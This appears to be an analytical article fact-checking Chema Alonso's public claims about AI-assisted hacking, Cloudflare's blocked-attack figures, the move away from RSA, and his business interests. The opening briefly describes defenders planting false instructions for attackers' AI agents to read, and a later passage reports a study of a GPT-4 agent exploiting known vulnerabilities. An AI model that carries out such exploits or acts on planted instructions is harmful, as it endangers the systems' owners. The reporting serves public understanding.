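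The Spanish technology press has written a good deal about prompt injection. Vallejo (2026), in *El 'prompt injection' ya tiene su propio contraataque*, called it cyberattackers' favourite weapon against AI systems over the previous two years, which is a journalist's judgement rather than a count. The article mainly reported that defenders had begun to use the technique too. An attacker's AI has to read the system it is attacking, so a defender can leave false instructions there. The weakness that makes chatbots easy to manipulate therefore also affects the AI tools that criminals use.

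### Exploiting vulnerabilities with a single prompt

On 22 November 2026, the technology site Computer Hoy published an article by Venegas (2026) that quotes Alonso as saying AI can "explotar vulnerabilidades con un solo prompt" (exploit vulnerabilities with a single prompt). Neither the original interview nor its date has been found. The quotation alone doesn't show whether he was describing a particular test or speaking loosely.

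An attack on a company usually takes several steps. The attacker looks for machines reachable from the internet, works out what software they run, finds a vulnerability, and writes or adapts code to exploit it. After getting in, the attacker often has more to do, because the valuable data may be on another machine. A chatbot that only answers questions can help with each step, but the attacker still has to carry it out. An AI agent is an LLM connected to tools, so it can run a program, read the result and choose what to do next. A person can start an agent with one prompt, and it may then take hundreds of steps on its own. The phrase "a single prompt" fairly describes the human effort, but it makes the attack sound simpler than it is.

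The claim was already partly true in 2024. Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested an agent built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on 15 known vulnerabilities. It exploited 87% of them when given the public description of each flaw and 7% without it. The sample was small and models have improved a great deal since, but the gap illustrates that exploiting a flaw somebody has already described is much easier than finding one.

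Cloudflare's *Adapting to AI penetration testing orchestrators* (2026) gave a similar warning on 13 November, in the same month as the article. It said that platforms such as ARTEX, which use AI to run security tests, had become increasingly powerful and enabled effective attacks on exposed infrastructure. Cloudflare sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in the threat looking serious.

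Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency with no product to sell, predicted in January 2024 that AI would almost certainly make cyberattacks more numerous and more damaging over the next two years, mainly by improving methods that attackers already used. It also expected AI to make hacking easier for beginners. The forecast came before AI agents were widely available, so it supports Alonso's general claim but not its details.

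Alonso was therefore right that AI has reduced the work an attack requires. The evidence does not show that anyone who can type a sentence can break into any system, as the quotation alone could suggest. The agent in the Illinois experiment rarely succeeded without a description of the flaw, and Cloudflare's warning concerned exposed systems. For a small business, the practical response is to install updates sooner, because criminals now need less time to turn a published flaw into an attack.

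In the March interview Alonso also discussed agents that compete in capture-the-flag contests, where teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to retrieve a hidden piece of text. SecuritySenses' headline ranks the agents with the top three hacking teams. Contests are a reasonable measure of skill, but the organisers make sure that each puzzle has a solution, while a real system may have no weakness that an attacker can exploit. The interview's other point, about chains of attacks that run round the clock, may matter more to most companies, because few small firms have anyone watching their network overnight at weekends.

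### The figure of 232 "billones"

The Computer Hoy headline has Alonso saying that Cloudflare blocks "232 billones" of attacks a day. The figure is probably a thousand times too large, because *billón*, which means a million million, is a common mistranslation of the English "billion", a thousand million. It is unclear whether Alonso or the site made the mistake.

| What the number counts | Per day | Per second |
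|---|---|---|
| 232 English billion blocked attacks | 232,000,000,000 | About 2.7 million |
| 232 Spanish *billones* of blocked attacks | 232,000,000,000,000 | About 2.7 thousand million |
| DDoS attacks that Cloudflare stopped, July to September 2026 | About 197,000 | About 2.3 |

Cloudflare's earlier figures support the smaller reading. In 2024 the company said it blocked an average of 209 billion (209 thousand million) threats a day. In its review of 2025, it reported total traffic of about 81 million web requests a second. The literal Spanish reading would mean that Cloudflare blocked more than thirty times as many attacks as it received requests that year, while the English reading would put blocked attacks at a plausible 3% or so of that traffic.

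Even the corrected figure of 232 billion attacks a day needs explaining, since it comes to about 28 for every person on Earth. Cloudflare (2026) reported stopping more than 8,200 DDoS attacks an hour in the third quarter of the year, or about 197,000 a day. In a DDoS attack, many computers flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. Cloudflare's daily total is less than a millionth of 232 billion, so the headline figure must count something much smaller than what people usually call an attack, most likely individual blocked requests. If so, a program that tries a thousand stolen passwords on one login page could add a thousand to the total, although its victim would call it one attack.

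In the rest of the headline quotation, Alonso says that removing Cloudflare from a country could affect its economy. Spain has seen a mild version of this during LaLiga's dispute with Cloudflare. LaLiga obtained a court order under which internet providers blocked some of Cloudflare's addresses during matches, and unrelated websites that shared those addresses also went offline. Alonso's claim is reasonable, but it also implies that relying heavily on Cloudflare is risky, because a country that suffers when the company is absent will also suffer when it has a technical fault.

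### The advice to abandon RSA

In early December 2026, Alonso urged readers to abandon RSA, an encryption method that relies on the difficulty of factoring. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from a product hundreds of digits long. A sufficiently large quantum computer could do it, so governments have been preparing to replace RSA. In 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, proposed ending its approval of the method by 2035.

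Alonso published the post in a week of alarm. Vallejo's *Varios de los criptógrafos más destacados del mundo crean un comité* (2026) reported on 30 November that 21 leading cryptographers had formed a group to review such emergencies, while some people claimed that AI had already broken RSA. The same day, Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, published new results on cryptography. García Villarejo's *Anthropic pone a prueba el cifrado del futuro y encuentra fallos* (2026) explained that Claude had found weaknesses in methods designed to resist quantum computers, but that these posed no immediate threat to current systems. Qué!'s *Anthropic no ha roto el cifrado de internet* (2026) then reported the company's denial that its AI had broken RSA-2048, which uses 2,048-bit keys.

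Anthropic's results concerned lattice cryptography, so they were not evidence against RSA itself. Lattice cryptography is the mathematics behind some of RSA's intended replacements, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that NIST published in August 2024.

In March 2025 Britain's NCSC told organisations to work out by 2028 which systems need new encryption, replace the most important ones by 2031 and finish the change by 2035.

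Alonso's "cuanto antes" ("as soon as possible") is compatible with a timetable that runs to 2035, because a large organisation has to start early to finish by then. It sounds more urgent, though, and a reader who saw only the title of his post could think that RSA had already failed. A bank that hurries to replace its encryption can lock out customers or introduce new flaws, so it needs time to list every system that uses RSA and test the replacement.

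His phrase "post-AI cryptography" is a good joke but a poor guide to what to install, since no standard has that name. An organisation that swapped RSA for elliptic-curve cryptography, the most common alternative today, would still be vulnerable to a quantum computer. The phrase also implies that some encryption is safe from whatever AI discovers next, and Anthropic's results that week were a reason to doubt that. Individuals can't replace RSA themselves. Websites, browser makers and phone manufacturers have to do it, and people get the change by installing updates.

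### Regulation, loss of control and extinction

There is no known dated statement by Alonso on AI regulation, humans losing control of AI systems or human extinction. He has published and spoken so much that he may well have addressed all three somewhere, so this is weak evidence that he avoids them. His views on them also can't be inferred from his other warnings, because someone who worries about AI-assisted hacking may think extinction is a serious possibility or a distraction, and may want strict laws or none.

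His employers' positions don't show what he thinks either. Meta refused in July 2025 to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, but Alonso joined more than a year later and may or may not agree with that decision.

### Whose interests the warnings serve

Alonso has spent his career at companies that benefit when people worry about security. Telefónica sold protection services while he worked there, including some he had helped create, and blocking attacks is part of Cloudflare's main business. 4YFN's *Chema Alonso*, a speaker biography from a technology conference, describes his role at Cloudflare as driving the company's expansion, especially in Europe and Latin America. His job was therefore commercial as well as technical, and his market included Spain.

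Cloudflare made similar arguments. In May 2026 it said that attackers were working faster and that organisations had to make their systems harder to exploit, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Cloudflare Highlights Emerging Risks and Realities of Frontier AI Models* (2026). A month earlier Cloudflare (2026) had told Spanish-speaking executives that their biggest risks that year did not come from obvious vulnerabilities, and that they needed systems that could adapt and recover in real time. But the agent in the Illinois experiment did far better when it had a published description of the flaw. This suggests that many companies should fix the obvious problems first, which is also cheaper than buying a new kind of system.

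He has smaller interests too. The Org's *Chema Alonso*, a business directory entry, lists him as an owner of 0xWord, which publishes the books on hacking AI that he advertises. 0xWord also sells *Quantum Security*, a book on quantum and post-quantum cryptography that was advertised on the same page as the RSA post. The directory also lists him as a *consejero*, which can mean a board member or an adviser, at the Spanish news agency Europa Press since July 2025. Such directories are often out of date, so both entries need confirmation. If the Europa Press entry is correct, he has a formal role at a company that supplies news to the media that quote him.

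These interests are a reason to check what he says, but they don't make it false. Much of his reputation rests on work that other people could test. *Chema Alonso*, a biography on the site of INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, says he has presented research at leading hacking conferences for over a decade. It reads like a biography supplied by the speaker, but the talks are on record. For example, he and his colleagues showed that a Bluetooth speaker could copy an iPhone's contacts, which anyone with the right equipment could try to repeat.

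Some of his advice also earned his employers nothing. Telefónica didn't profit when people taped over their webcams. He wrote about LightShed, a tool that removes the protection artists add to their pictures, in July 2025, between leaving Telefónica and joining Cloudflare. When he told readers to abandon RSA, he was working for Meta, which has no obvious product to sell to people who follow the advice. The book on post-quantum cryptography is a modest incentive by comparison.

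The Computer Hoy statements deserve more suspicion than the rest. The claim about a single prompt came without a repeatable test, and the figure of 232 *billones*, which promoted his employer, was a thousand times too large. The timing was also odd, because Economía Digital had already reported his move to Meta, yet the article praised Cloudflare in his name on the evening before he started his new job. Its headline accurately called him an "ethical hacker", but giving his job at Cloudflare instead would have helped readers judge the praise.
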